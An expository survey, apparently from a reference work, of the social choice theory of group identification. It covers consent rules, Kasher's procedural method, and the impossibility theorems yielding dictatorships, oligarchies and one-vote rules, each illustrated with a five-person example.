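The unanimity rule satisfies this condition because every member can exclude anyone, and the inclusive rule satisfies it because every member can admit anyone. A rule that requires a person's own claim and majority agreement also satisfies it, since people can always keep themselves out. Majority rule in a group of five does not, because no member can settle a case regardless of what the other four think.

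Fioravanti and Tohmé use the two halves of extreme liberalism to single out the inclusive and unanimity rules. The liberal principle is about whether people name themselves, while extreme liberalism also covers their opinions about others. The first half of extreme liberalism requires J to have at least one member if anyone names anyone. They prove that the inclusive rule is the only one that satisfies this half together with consensus, monotonicity and strong independence.

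The theorem has a short proof that does not use monotonicity. The inclusive rule satisfies the conditions, since it admits everyone named by anybody. Suppose another rule also satisfies them. Consensus prevents it from admitting a person nobody names, so in some profile it must exclude a person somebody names.

Member 4 in the five-person table can stand for that person, since only members 3 and 4 name 4. If we delete every opinion in favour of anyone else, then C_3 = {4}, C_4 = {4} and the other three lists are empty. The opinions about member 4 have not changed, so 4 stays out of J by strong independence. Nobody names the other four, so they stay out by consensus. J is therefore empty although members 3 and 4 both name someone. This violates the first half of extreme liberalism, so no such rule exists.

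The second half requires that J not be the whole group if anyone leaves anyone out. Together with consensus and strong independence, this requirement leaves only the unanimity rule. Suppose a rule admits member 2 although member 3 does not name 2. If the opinions about 2 stay the same and everyone names every member other than 2, strong independence keeps 2 in J and consensus admits the rest. J is then the whole group although member 3 has left out member 2, which contradicts the requirement.

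Fioravanti and Tohmé's own proofs begin with an extra step. For the inclusive rule, they use monotonicity to remove all but one of the excluded person's supporters. The 2019 preprint also claims that both theorems need monotonicity, and offers a rule for each that is meant to violate only that condition. Both examples fail:

- **For the inclusive rule:** The example is the rule mentioned earlier that admits people who have everyone's support or that of a minority. In a group of five, suppose that three people name member 4 and nobody names anyone else. The rule admits nobody, which violates the first half of extreme liberalism.
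- **For the unanimity rule:** The example admits everyone whom the whole group names. If there is no such person, it admits those whom member 1 alone names, unless member 1 names the whole group. When three people each name only themselves, it admits member 1. If members 1 and 3 then also name 2, it admits only 2. Member 1 has lost their place although the opinions about 1 are the same, which violates strong independence.

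Consensus and strong independence are both necessary. A rule that always admits everyone satisfies monotonicity, strong independence and the first half of extreme liberalism, but not consensus. Another of Fioravanti and Tohmé's rules violates only strong independence. It works like Kasher and Rubinstein's rule with a growing core, except that newcomers do not have to claim to belong. If nobody has everyone's support at the start, it uses the inclusive rule. If members 1, 2 and 3 each name only themselves, it admits all three. If 1 and 3 then also name 2, member 2 becomes the core, and because 2 names nobody else, 1 and 3 are no longer admitted.

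With consensus and strong independence, the liberal principle leads to self-declaration by the same method. When only one person has any support, that person must be admitted if J is not to be empty. The liberal principle requires J to be nonempty if that person claims membership, while extreme liberalism requires it if anyone votes for them. The second half of each condition gives the matching power to exclude.

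### When every opinion counts in both directions

The two halves of extreme liberalism conflict when people disagree. In the five-person table, members 1 and 2 name member 2 and the other three do not. Under consensus and strong independence, the first half requires including member 2 and the second requires excluding them. So no rule for a group of two or more can satisfy consensus, strong independence, and full extreme liberalism together.

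Fioravanti and Tohmé also reach an impossibility, but by a different argument. They show that no rule satisfies extreme liberalism, symmetry and weak independence together. Extreme liberalism implies the liberal principle, so by Sung and Dimitrov's theorem only the liberal rule could satisfy all three. But the liberal rule violates extreme liberalism. If two people each name only the other, the rule admits nobody because neither claims to belong, even though each has named someone.

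Symmetry alone is enough to contradict extreme liberalism. Suppose each person in a group of two or more names only themselves. Any two members are then symmetric, because both name themselves, neither names the other and nobody else names either. The rule must therefore admit everybody or nobody. But extreme liberalism requires it to admit somebody, because people have named someone, and to exclude somebody, because people have left someone out.

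Extreme liberalism is easy to satisfy without other conditions. In any group of two or more, a rule that always admits only member 1 satisfies it, just as it satisfies the liberal principle. This rule also satisfies monotonicity and strong independence because it ignores every opinion.

Extreme liberalism is also compatible with consensus if the group gives up symmetry and strong independence. One such rule admits everyone whom the whole group names. If there is no such person, it admits the lowest-numbered member whom anybody names. This rule violates symmetry because it uses the numbering to choose between people whose positions in the group's opinions are the same. It violates strong independence because member 2 can lose a place when someone names member 1.

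## How can self-declaration be combined with the consent of others?

A decisive member settles a case alone, but many decisions give weight to a person's own claim and still require others to support it. Samet and Schmeidler's example is the right to stand for high political office. People usually can't make themselves candidates, but they need only a fairly small group of supporters, not a majority. By contrast, each reader decides which books to read, and roughly a simple majority decides who becomes president.

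A group can combine self-declaration with the consent of others either by fixing the number of people who must agree with a member's opinion of themselves or by starting with a few accepted members and letting them bring in others.

### Two quotas

A *consent rule* has two quotas, s and t:

- Members who name themselves belong exactly when at least s people, themselves included, name them.
- Members who do not name themselves stay out exactly when at least t people, themselves included, leave them off their lists.

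The 1998 version of Samet and Schmeidler's paper has a single quota for both cases. The name "consent rules" comes from their 2003 article.

With s = t = 2, everyone needs one other person to agree with what they say about themselves. In the five-person table, members 1, 2 and 4 claim to belong and at least one other person names each of them, so they get in. Member 5 also claims to belong, but nobody else names them, so they stay out. Member 3 does not claim to belong and member 1 agrees, so member 3 stays out too, even though members 2, 4 and 5 all name them. The result is {1, 2, 4}, which none of the four simple rules gives.

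Some pairs of quotas lead to absurd results. Suppose that s = t = 4 in a group of five, and that two other people name member 2. If 2 claims to belong, only three people, including 2, support the claim, one too few, so 2 stays out. If 2 denies belonging, only three people support the denial, also one too few, so 2 gets in. Junker (2022) points out in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* that rejected claimants could then get in by denying that they belong.

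Monotonicity rules this out. Someone who claims to belong needs s − 1 votes from others to get in. Someone who denies it gets in only if fewer than t people leave them off, which takes n − t + 1 votes from others. Naming oneself must never hurt, so s − 1 ≤ n − t + 1, or s + t ≤ n + 2. In the absurd case, s + t is 8 and the limit is 7. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, drop this limit because they study the difficulty of computing how an outsider could change the result by adding, removing or dividing members.

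The gap between the two numbers, n + 2 − s − t, is the number of other votes that a member's own opinion is worth. For five people it is 7 − s − t:

| Rule | s | t | Worth of own opinion, in votes | Result in the five-person table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 1 | 1 | 5 | {1, 2, 4, 5} |
| One other person must agree | 2 | 2 | 3 | {1, 2, 4} |
| Own claim plus a majority | 3 | 1 | 3 | {1} |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 1 | {1, 3} |
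| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | 1 | {1} |
| Inclusive | 1 | 5 | 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| One vote from somebody else | 2 | 5 | 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

Under the liberal rule, a member's own opinion counts as five votes, more than the other four members' votes combined. Fioravanti and Tohmé note that the unanimity and inclusive rules also belong to this family, one with quotas of n and 1 and the other with quotas of 1 and n. Under those two rules and majority rule, members' opinions of themselves count the same as anyone else's. The rule in the last row ignores those opinions, so it is impartial. The family therefore ranges from pure self-declaration to rules that ignore what people say about themselves.

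Samet and Schmeidler describe the rules with equal quotas as weighted majority votes. Each member has one vote on each other member and n + 2 − 2s votes on themselves. With s = 2 and five people, members have three of the seven votes on their own case. Member 3 loses by four to three, because 3's own three votes and member 1's single vote against 3 outweigh the three votes in favour from members 2, 4 and 5.

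### Why these rules and no others

The consent rules are exactly the rules that satisfy symmetry, monotonicity and strong independence. Samet and Schmeidler's version of symmetry requires that if people swap names, both as judges and as the people judged, the outcome changes only by the same swap. Kasher and Rubinstein's version compares two people within one profile, but it has the same effect under strong independence.

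The theorem follows from applying the conditions one at a time. Strong independence means that only opinions about member 4 can affect 4's status. Symmetry means that it doesn't matter which of the others name 4, so 4's status depends only on whether 4 claims to belong and how many others name 4. Symmetry also requires the same standard for everyone. Monotonicity means that extra votes never hurt, so there is one minimum number of other votes for people who claim to belong and another for people who don't. The first minimum cannot exceed the second. These two minimums determine s and t.

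For five people, 21 pairs of quotas meet the condition s + t ≤ 7. Two of these pairs ignore all opinions, with one admitting nobody (s = 6, t = 1) and the other admitting everybody (s = 1, t = 6). Consensus excludes these two and leaves 19 rules. A critic who rejects only the liberal principle and accepts the strong version of independence must choose from the 18 rules other than self-declaration.

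The first half of the liberal principle requires a quota of s = 1, and the second requires t = 1. A group that wants to check people's claims without admitting anyone against their will can set t at 1 and choose a higher s.

Samet and Schmeidler's 1998 version adds duality, which requires that asking who is not a J always give an answer that matches asking who is. Under the reversed question, people who claimed to belong become people who deny it, so the two quotas swap. The answers therefore always match only if s = t. For five people, this leaves three rules: the liberal rule, the rule that requires one other person's agreement, and majority rule.

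Duality is a questionable condition for the right to stand for office. With s = t = 2, the four others can together make someone a candidate against their will. Setting t = 1 while keeping s = 2 would prevent this and still require each willing candidate to have one other supporter, but duality requires s = t.

Adding anonymity to these conditions leaves only majority rule. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if the judges exchange their lists while the people judged keep their places. A person's opinion of themselves then counts as one vote like any other, so s + t = n + 1. Since duality makes the quotas equal, both must be (n + 1)/2, which is a whole number only if n is odd. In a group of four, for example, no rule meets all the conditions. The highest equal quotas a consent rule can have in such a group are s = t = 3, under which a majority of the other three people decides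 and the person's own opinion doesn't count.

None of the three basic conditions gives special weight to a person's opinion of themselves. Symmetry allows such weight because it always renames a person as judge and candidate together, so each person stays linked to the question about them. Samet and Schmeidler suggest that rights may rest on the more basic idea that such links matter. That idea leaves open whether the link gives a person a right or a liability.

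They also derive the liberal rule from a second idea of self-determination. The first was that outsiders' opinions about insiders must not matter. The second, *affirmative self-determination*, requires the members of a group to be the same people as those who are fit to define it. To find the definers, the group swaps the rows and columns of the table of opinions, so that the opinions each person gave become the opinions about that person, and applies the same rule again.

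Member 5, whom nobody else names, shows why this leads to self-declaration. Under strong independence, what 5 says about others cannot affect whether 5 belongs, so we can suppose that 5 names everybody. Everyone then names 5 in the turned table, which makes 5 a definer and therefore a member. This is an odd test of fitness to judge, since anyone can pass it by naming everybody. The 1998 proof also uses monotonicity and duality. The published version replaces duality with a condition against degenerate rules, according to Ju (2013), *On the characterization of liberalism by Samet and Schmeidler*.

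*On reaching social consent* (Cho and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) derives the whole family of consent rules from symmetry and two new conditions, separability and individual monotonicity. The result also covers decisions with more than two possible answers, if the group is large enough. The family can also be derived using strategy-proofness.

### Rights that depend on consent

The same idea applies outside group membership. The United States Constitution lets the president make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree. *Individual Powers and Social Consent* (Ju, 2006) uses this example to introduce a general model in which a society accepts or rejects each issue on a list. A person has a *power* over an issue if the decision follows that person's opinion exactly when enough people share it. As in a consent rule, each power has one quota for a yes and another for a no. If both quotas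 are one, the person decides the issue alone, and if both are n + 1, the power is void. A *system of powers* assigns a person and a pair of quotas to every issue.

In group identification, each issue is whether a particular person belongs to the group, and that person has the power over it. Ju's model doesn't fix these links in advance. There may be more issues than people, and one person may have power over several. People may also be neutral. The quotas can then vary with the number who express a view, and a further quota applies when the person with power over the issue is neutral.

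Ju replaces symmetry with *symmetric linkage*, which requires the rule to treat everyone and their issues alike under at least one assignment of issues to people. Suppose one issue is John's and another is Paul's. If John gets his way on his issue when everyone else opposes him, Paul must get his way on his issue when everyone else opposes him. Ju proves that a rule satisfies monotonicity, independence and symmetric linkage exactly when a system of powers describes it. Each rule has essentially only one such system, and the power over an issue belongs either to a single person or equally to everybody.

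Adding anonymity leaves only rules that give everyone equal power over every issue. Neutrality requires that the names of the issues make no difference. If it replaces anonymity, either everyone has equal power and the quotas are the same for every issue, or one person has power over all the issues. That person may be a dictator, or may have much less power and need many others to agree.

In an earlier paper, *Rights and Consent*, Ju (2004) calls these powers rights and gives the example of smokers, who may smoke only where enough other people accept it. Ju also has a theoretical reason for making rights conditional, which goes back to the conflict Amartya Sen identified between individual rights and shared preferences.

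The same conflict arises in group identification when people have preferences about the whole outcome. Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two people and a salacious book. The first would like to read it but cares most that the second does. The second would rather not read it but cares most that the first doesn't. If each decides for themselves, the first reads it and the second doesn't, yet both would prefer the reverse. The conflict disappears if people care more about their own reading than about anyone else's.

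Ju investigates how much rights must be weakened to guarantee efficiency, meaning that the outcome is never one that everybody would agree to change. Decisive rights cannot guarantee this, even when preferences have a very simple form. The only efficient rules that satisfy independence and symmetric linkage are close to majority voting, given an assumption about the possible links that holds for group identification. Under these rules, people can exercise their rights only if about half of the group agrees, so a right does little more than let its holder break ties. A group that expects its members to care mainly about their own status has little reason to weaken rights this much for the sake of efficiency.

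### Building the group in steps

Consent rules count the votes of people the group excludes. In the five-person table with s = t = 2, person 4 gets in only because person 3 names 4, although 3 does not belong. If membership gives people insight into who else belongs, it may be better to count only the opinions of those already accepted. That requires giving up strong independence, because opinions about 3 then help determine whether 3's opinion of 4 counts.

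Kasher's method combines self-declaration with the consent of others. It begins with the people whom everyone names, the "incontrovertible core", then adds anyone named by at least one person already in, and repeats this until nobody is left to add. In the table, the core is {1}. Member 1 names 2, member 2 names 3, and member 3 names 4. None of these four names 5, so the result is {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Dimitrov, Sung and Xu (2006), in *Procedural Group Identification*, explain that each new member may have a different view of what it means to belong, and that Kasher wanted the group's identity to reflect the full range of its members' views. For a people with several traditions, the core alone might contain only those who fit every one.

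A variant adds people in the same way but starts with everyone who claims to belong. In the table it starts with {1, 2, 4, 5}, and since member 2 names 3, everybody is admitted. This variant never admits fewer people than Kasher's method, because anyone the whole group names has also named themselves.

Kasher and Rubinstein's rule with a growing core sets a stricter test for newcomers, because everyone already in the group must approve them. In this table, the group stops growing at {1, 2} because members 1 and 2 do not both approve anyone else. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) includes versions of this test with and without the requirement that newcomers claim to belong.

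Dimitrov and colleagues prove that Kasher's method is the only rule that satisfies consensus and two new conditions:

- **Equal treatment of insiders' views:** Suppose that one person withdraws a vote for member 4 and another person gives 4 a vote instead. If the first belonged before the change and the second belongs after it, the status of 4 stays the same.
- **Irrelevance of an outsider's view:** If someone who does not belong adds a vote for any member, that member's status stays the same, unless the new vote makes the support unanimous.

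Member 5's case shows how these conditions work. If 5 withdraws their vote for themselves, nobody names 5, so consensus keeps 5 out. If 5 then restores the vote, 5 still stays out, because the vote comes from an outsider and does not make the support unanimous. The general proof repeats this argument to show that members can get in only through the core. Equal treatment of insiders' views then helps to show that everyone the core reaches does get in.

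The variant that starts with self-declared members needs a different condition on outsiders, which is that their votes may matter only when they vote for themselves. It also needs a strong form of monotonicity, under which extra votes never remove anybody from the group. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that this variant is the only rule that satisfies these two conditions together with consensus and equal treatment of insiders' views.

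None of the four conditions alone requires a rule to accept people's own claims, but together they do. Suppose that a rule satisfies all four but leaves out member 5, who claims to belong. If we delete every vote for members 1 to 4, then 5 stays out by monotonicity, and the other four are out by consensus. If each of these four then names 5, the result doesn't change, because they are outsiders. But everybody now names 5, so by consensus the rule must admit 5, which is a contradiction.

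Equal treatment then admits people who do not claim to belong, such as member 3. If member 2's vote for member 3 came from member 3 instead, member 3 would be claiming to belong and would get in. Because member 2 belongs before this change and member 3 belongs after it, equal treatment requires member 3's status to be the same in both cases. Member 3 therefore belongs in the original profile too.

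### Which conditions the procedures break

Kasher's method and the variant both violate strong independence. If member 2 stops naming member 3, Kasher's method stops at {1, 2}, and member 4 loses their place although nobody has changed their mind about 4. This doesn't violate weak independence, because the status of 3 has changed as well. Both methods satisfy weak independence, since we can tell whether member 4 belongs if we know who else belongs and what everyone thinks of 4.

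Like Kasher's method, the variant satisfies consensus, symmetry and monotonicity. Neither is the liberal rule, so by Sung and Dimitrov's theorem both must violate the liberal principle. Kasher's method violates both halves. If each of the five people names only themselves, the core is empty and nobody gets in. If member 1 names the whole group and the other four name only member 1, everybody gets in, although those four do not claim to belong. The variant violates only the second half, for example by admitting member 3 in the five-person table.

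The 2003 version of *Procedural Group Identification* keeps Kasher and Rubinstein's other conditions but weakens the liberal principle. For the variant, the weaker principle still requires that somebody be admitted if anyone claims to belong, but it forbids admitting everyone only if some people don't claim to belong and have no support except perhaps from one another. The 2003 version needs six conditions for the variant and seven for Kasher's method. The revised paper reduces these to four and three.

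The procedures also violate duality, as Kasher and Rubinstein point out about Kasher's method. The table below shows the result when the five people list those who do not belong and the procedure builds the set of outsiders from these lists.

| Starting set | Who belongs if people list members | Who belongs if people list outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People whom everyone lists | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
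| People who list themselves | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1} |

No one is on all five lists of outsiders, so under Kasher's method there are no outsiders and everyone belongs to the group. The variant starts with member 3, the only one who lists themselves as an outsider. Member 3 also lists members 2 and 5, and member 2 lists member 4, which leaves only member 1 in the group. The same opinions produce a group of five or a group of one, depending on how the organisers phrase the question.

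Some rules that give certain judges more influence avoid this. Samet and Schmeidler describe one that satisfies duality, symmetry and monotonicity. It accepts the people whom everyone names and rejects those whom no one names. For each of the others, it compares the number of these accepted people who name them with the number of these rejected people who do not. The person is accepted if the first number is larger and rejected if the second is larger, and their own opinion breaks a tie. In the five-person table, member 2 is accepted because of member 1's support, and the other three decide for themselves, so the result is {1, 2, 4, 5}. The drawback is that people whom nobody considers members can help to keep others out.

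### Where should a procedure start?

Kasher and Rubinstein considered the starting set the main obstacle to justifying Kasher's method, because it is difficult to explain why the process should begin with the people whom everyone names rather than, for example, those who name themselves.

The theorems of Dimitrov and colleagues clarify this choice but do not settle it. Outsiders who begin to claim membership get in under the variant, but under Kasher's method they get in only if everybody else already names them. Choosing a starting set therefore raises the original question of whether a person's own word is enough.

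Each starting set has a serious weakness. Kasher's method gives everyone a veto over the core, including people who end up outside the group. If member 5 stops naming member 1, the core is empty and the group shrinks from four people to none. The condition on outsiders' views allows this because it makes an exception for unanimous support. Under the variant, member 5 can get in without anyone else's support and then admit whomever they like.

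A group could also start with the people a majority names. In the table these are members 1 and 3, who bring in 2 and 4. The result is still {1, 2, 3, 4} if member 5 turns against member 1. But under this rule, an outsider's vote could help create the majority that puts somebody in the starting set. The group would also have to explain why outsiders' opinions should count at the start but not afterwards.

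### Quotas or trusted judges

With fixed quotas, all votes about another person have the same weight, whoever casts them. This makes the effect of each vote easy to predict, because a change of opinion about member 3 can affect only member 3. In a procedure where members bring in others, the same change can also affect everyone 3 would have brought in. Someone who loses their place this way may find it hard to accept, since nobody's opinion of them has worsened.

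The procedures give more weight to people already in the group, but Kasher's method and the variant count only their positive votes. Under Kasher's method, member 3 gets in through member 2 even though member 1, the only person everyone accepts, does not name 3. One lenient insider can admit a newcomer, who can then admit others. Requiring all insiders to agree prevents this, but it lets a single strict insider keep everyone else out.

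Quotas suit a group whose members are about equally good at judging one another, such as colleagues drawing up a list of candidates for dean. The procedures are easier to justify when outsiders cannot easily recognise a member, as in a specialised craft. Even then, the group must be able to defend its choice of first judges to the people those judges turn away.

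## Why do dictators and oligarchies appear when the question changes?

Majority rule, self-declaration and the other consent rules that satisfy consensus can all admit everybody. For some questions, neither "everybody" nor "nobody" makes sense as an answer. Kasher and Rubinstein also study groups whose members all agree that the category includes someone but not everyone. Each member must then list at least one person but not the whole group, and the same restriction applies to J.

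Majority rule cannot guarantee that a group admits some of its members and excludes others. Suppose that in a group of three, member 1 names 1 and 2, member 2 names 1 and 3, and member 3 names 2 and 3. Each person has two votes, so majority rule admits all three, although every member left somebody out. Changing the quota does not help. A rule that requires all three votes admits nobody in this example. A rule that requires only one vote admits everybody when all three name only themselves, and self-declaration does the same.

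In a group of three or more, the only rule that now satisfies both consensus and strong independence is dictatorship, under which J is always the list submitted by one fixed member. Kasher and Rubinstein take this theorem from *Algebraic aggregation theory*, a 1986 paper by Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn. In a group of two, a rule that picks member 1 whenever the two disagree also satisfies both conditions.

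Neither condition is enough alone. A rule that always admits the same people satisfies strong independence but not consensus. A rule that admits whoever has the most votes, and uses a fixed list if everybody ties, satisfies consensus but can violate strong independence. Suppose member 1 of a five-person group has three votes and nobody else has more than one, so only member 1 is admitted. If member 3 then goes from one vote to four, member 3 replaces member 1, although nobody has changed their mind about member 1.

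### How power shrinks to one person

Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for ‘Who is a J’ Impossibility Theorem*, proves the theorem by asking which coalitions can get a person admitted. Under strong independence, a person's status depends only on who names them. A coalition is *winning* if a person is admitted when exactly its members name them. Saporiti's eight lemmas reduce to four steps, which a group of five can illustrate.

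The first step is to show that, for any coalition, either its support or the support of the rest of the group is enough to admit a member, and that the answer is the same for every member. Suppose members 1 and 2 name everyone except 4, while members 3, 4 and 5 name everyone except 3. By consensus, 1, 2 and 5 get in, so 3 and 4 cannot both get in. Now suppose members 1 and 2 name only 3, while the other three name only 4. By consensus, 1, 2 and 5 stay out, so 3 and 4 cannot both stay out. Members 3 and 4 each have the same supporters in both profiles, so by strong independence exactly one of them gets in each time. The support of {1, 2} is therefore enough for member 3 exactly when the support of {3, 4, 5} is not enough for member 4. Comparing members 5 and 4 in the same way shows that {1, 2} can admit member 5 exactly when it can admit member 3, and the same argument extends to everyone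 else.

Next, if two coalitions win, the people who belong to both also win. Suppose that {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are winning coalitions. Suppose also that {1, 2, 3} names member 1, {2, 3, 4} names member 2, {1, 4, 5} names member 3, and everyone names members 4 and 5. Members 1, 2, 4 and 5 get in, so member 3 must stay out. Therefore {1, 4, 5} loses, and by the first step {2, 3} wins. Two winning coalitions must always have somebody in common, because otherwise the empty coalition would win and a person whom nobody names would get in, which consensus rules out.

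Any winning coalition of two or more people can now be made smaller. For any member h, either h wins alone or everyone in the group except h wins. In the second case, the coalition still wins without h, because its remaining members belong to both winning coalitions, and the members shared by two winning coalitions also win. The whole group wins by consensus, so starting there and repeating this step eventually leaves one person who wins alone.

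Suppose this person is member 2. Every coalition that includes 2 wins, since otherwise its opponents would win and would share no member with {2}. Every coalition without 2 loses, because its opponents include 2. So people get in exactly when member 2 names them.

The argument resembles a textbook proof of Arrow's theorem. In Arrow's setting, people rank three or more options, and the group's ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. A coalition that can impose its view on one pair of options can impose it on every pair, and any such coalition with more than one member contains a smaller one, until one person remains. The pairs are connected because the group's ranking must be consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. In group identification, the ban on admitting everybody or nobody connects the questions about different people.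 Without the ban, the group can settle each person's case separately by majority vote.

The shrinking argument doesn't depend on the five people judging themselves, so it would work just as well if they were judging three or more paintings.

The theorem's importance depends on why the group rules out "everybody". Saporiti's example is a group of countries that judge which of them are democracies. If each country leaves out at least one, a verdict that all are democracies contradicts every country's opinion, but it may do little harm. The restriction is harder to drop when the members of each category have a task to perform.

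Maniquet and Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results*, give examples with three or more categories. A draft board must send some conscripts to each service, and a charity must choose a chair, a secretary and a treasurer from its members. If every proposal fills every category and the outcome must too, dictatorships are again the only rules that satisfy unanimity and strong independence. The theorem holds when there are more people than categories, or when the two numbers are equal and at least four. An earlier theorem covers three people and three categories. Kasher and Rubinstein's restriction is the same requirement that every category be filled, applied to two categories.

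Maniquet and Mongin find the choice between unanimity and independence hard, since both are defensible. For a charity's offices, though, independence seems easier to give up, for the same reason as on a committee with a fixed number of seats.

### Classes without names

A society may also want to know how it divides into groups without fixing the names or number of the groups in advance. In Kasher and Rubinstein's version, each member divides everyone into classes, and a rule combines these divisions into one. A division shows only who belongs with whom, so someone who thinks members 1 and 2 are the only Js submits the same division as someone who thinks they are the only people who are not Js.

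Consensus now means that two people share a class if everyone puts them together, and do not if everyone puts them apart. Independence means that whether two people share a class depends only on the opinions about that pair. Majority voting on each pair satisfies both conditions, but the results may not fit together:

| | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | together | together | together |
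| **Member 2** | together | apart | apart |
| **Member 3** | apart | together | apart |
| **Majority** | together | together | apart |

If 1 shares a class with 2, and 2 shares a class with 3, then 1 and 3 must be in the same class, but the majority puts them apart. The group could repair this by merging all three into one class, but that would violate independence. Suppose members 2 and 3 change their minds and put everybody in separate classes. The majority no longer puts any pair together, so the group has no reason to merge the classes, and 1 and 3 are now apart although nobody has changed their mind about that pair.

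For three or more people, the only rules that satisfy both conditions are *oligarchies*. An oligarchy puts two people together exactly when every member of a fixed set, the oligarchs, does. Kasher and Rubinstein state only the first half of consensus, and that half alone also allows a rule that always puts everyone in one class. *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations* (Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra, 2010) states the theorem with both halves and shows that a ban on that rule can replace the second half.

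The proof about coalitions shows why several people can keep their power here. Suppose one coalition can put 1 and 2 together, and another can put 2 and 3 together. If both do so, 1 and 3 also end up together, even if only the people in both coalitions want this. The overlap of two winning coalitions therefore also wins, and taking overlaps repeatedly can produce smaller winning coalitions. But the group may leave everyone apart, so it is no longer true that either a coalition or its opponents must win. The shrinking can therefore stop before it reaches a single person. It stops at the smallest winning coalition, and each of its members can veto putting two people together.

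An oligarchy may consist of one person or of the whole group. If all members must have equal power as judges, the oligarchy is the whole group, and two people share a class only if every member puts them together. A single member who puts each person in a separate class can then impose that division on the whole society.

### Three or more named groups

Censuses use named groups. The British census of 2011 had 18 ethnic categories and the Chinese census of 2010 had 56, according to *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017). In the paper's model, each member assigns every person to one of three or more groups, and the rule must also put each person in exactly one. A group may stay empty, unlike the charity's offices.

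The main condition is *independence of irrelevant opinions*. Who belongs to group J may depend only on opinions about who is and is not a J. If someone thinks that member 1 is not a J, then whether they put member 1 in K or in L must not affect who belongs to J.

Plurality rule, which puts each person in the group that gets the most votes for them, violates this condition. Suppose three of seven members put member 1 in J and the other four put member 1 in K, so member 1 goes to K. If two of those four switch to L, J has the most votes and member 1 moves there, even though no one has changed their mind about who is a J.

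Cho and Ju also require *non-degeneracy*, which means that nobody's group is fixed in advance. Only *one-vote rules* meet both conditions. Under these rules, a single opinion decides each person's group, but that opinion can be about someone else. For example, a one-vote rule could put member 1 in the group that member 2 chooses for member 3.

Dictators and oligarchies appear because power again shrinks to smaller sets, but the sets now contain opinions instead of people. With five people, there are 25 opinions, one for each judge and each person judged. Cho and Ju show that the same standard must apply to every group, so a set of opinions can be called winning if member 1 goes to a group when exactly those opinions name it. Member 1 must end up in exactly one group, so however the 25 opinions are divided among J, K and L, exactly one of the three sets is winning.

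A winning set can be split in two so that one part names J, the other names K, and all the remaining opinions name L. The remaining opinions lose, because they would lose if the winning set were undivided, so one of the two parts must win. Repeating the split leaves a single winning opinion, and member 1 always goes to the group that this opinion names. The split needs a third group, which is why majority rule is possible with two groups but not with three.

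In a group of three or more, Samet and Schmeidler's version of symmetry, which is about swapping names, then brings back the liberal rule. Suppose that member 2's opinion of member 1 decides member 1's group. If members 2 and 3 swap names, member 3's opinion of member 1 should decide it instead, but only one opinion can. Such swaps leave only member 1's opinion of themselves unchanged, so that opinion must decide. A group of two is again an exception, with three other possible rules.

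*Fairness in group identification* shows that replacing symmetry with equal treatment of equals allows three further families of rules: "strong one-vote", "one-row" and "one-column".

Cho and Ju offer their theorem as a justification for letting people state their own ethnicity, as the British census does. How convincing this justification is depends on the theorem's conditions, and Cho and Ju describe a case in which one of them, independence, would be a mistake. If a club has non-members, regular members and honorary members, a vote to make someone an honorary member is also evidence that they deserve at least regular membership. Independence makes more sense for ethnic groups, which have no such order.

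The requirement that everyone belong to exactly one group matters just as much. If people may belong to no group, a society can use a form of consent rule and leave unclassified anyone whose claim has too little support. This rule satisfies independence of irrelevant opinions with any quota. A society can also keep people in their present group unless they want to move and enough others support the move, which satisfies a slightly weaker form of independence. A census office that wants to check people's claims therefore has alternatives if it can accept an "unclassified" category or use earlier records.

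Craven also reaches self-declaration for several categories, but by extending Kasher and Rubinstein's original theorem. The liberal principle becomes "accountability", which requires that if someone claims to belong to a category but the rule puts them elsewhere, somebody else is in that category. Craven combines this with unanimity, weak independence and weaker forms of monotonicity and symmetry.

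Suppose that a musician, h, claims to play jazz, but the rule puts h in blues. The proof changes the profile three times:

1. Everyone adopts the rule's decision about each of the other musicians. Unanimity keeps the others where they were, and weak independence keeps h in blues.
2. Everyone except h now says that h plays blues. By monotonicity h stays there, so by accountability somebody else must be in jazz.
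3. Each of the people in jazz still claims to play jazz, but everyone else now says that they play blues. They are in the same position as h, so the rule must treat them all alike. Nobody else can be in jazz, so accountability requires the rule to put all of them there, including h.

Between the second and third profiles, h moves from blues to jazz even though nobody has changed their mind about h and nobody else has moved. This violates weak independence.

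Craven describes Cho and Ju's condition as allowing only opinions about a person to affect that person's group, but it also allows opinions about other people, as long as they concern the same group. A critic of self-declaration who rejects accountability can adopt plurality rule with suitable tie-breaking, which satisfies all of Craven's other conditions. But Cho and Ju's conditions rule out plurality even without symmetry.

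### Splitting one question into two

Miller showed in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification* (2006) that one-vote rules also follow if splitting a question into two must not change the result. Under *meet separability*, which covers questions joined by "and", a list of people who are officers and gentlemen must contain exactly the names on both separate lists. Under *join separability*, which covers "or", a list of Iberians must match the combined lists of Spaniards and Portuguese.

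Majority rule fails the first test. Suppose one judge says member 1 is both an officer and a gentleman, a second says only an officer, and a third says only a gentleman. Majority rule puts member 1 on the list of officers and on the list of gentlemen, with two votes out of three for each, but not on the list of people who are both, because only one judge says so.

The unanimity rule passes this test, because everyone agrees that a person belongs to both groups exactly when everyone agrees that the person belongs to each. But it fails the test for "or". If half the judges think someone is Spanish and the other half think the same person is Portuguese, everyone agrees that the person is Iberian, yet the person is on neither the Spanish list nor the Portuguese one. The inclusive rule passes the test for "or" but fails the test for "and".

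Given non-degeneracy, Miller proves that meet separability allows only *agreement rules*, under which every opinion in a fixed set for each person must be favourable for that person to get in. Join separability allows only *nomination rules*, under which one favourable opinion from a fixed set is enough. If a rule is of both kinds, any opinion in the nomination set is enough to admit a person, but every opinion in the agreement set is necessary. Both sets must therefore consist of the same single opinion, which makes the rule a one-vote rule.

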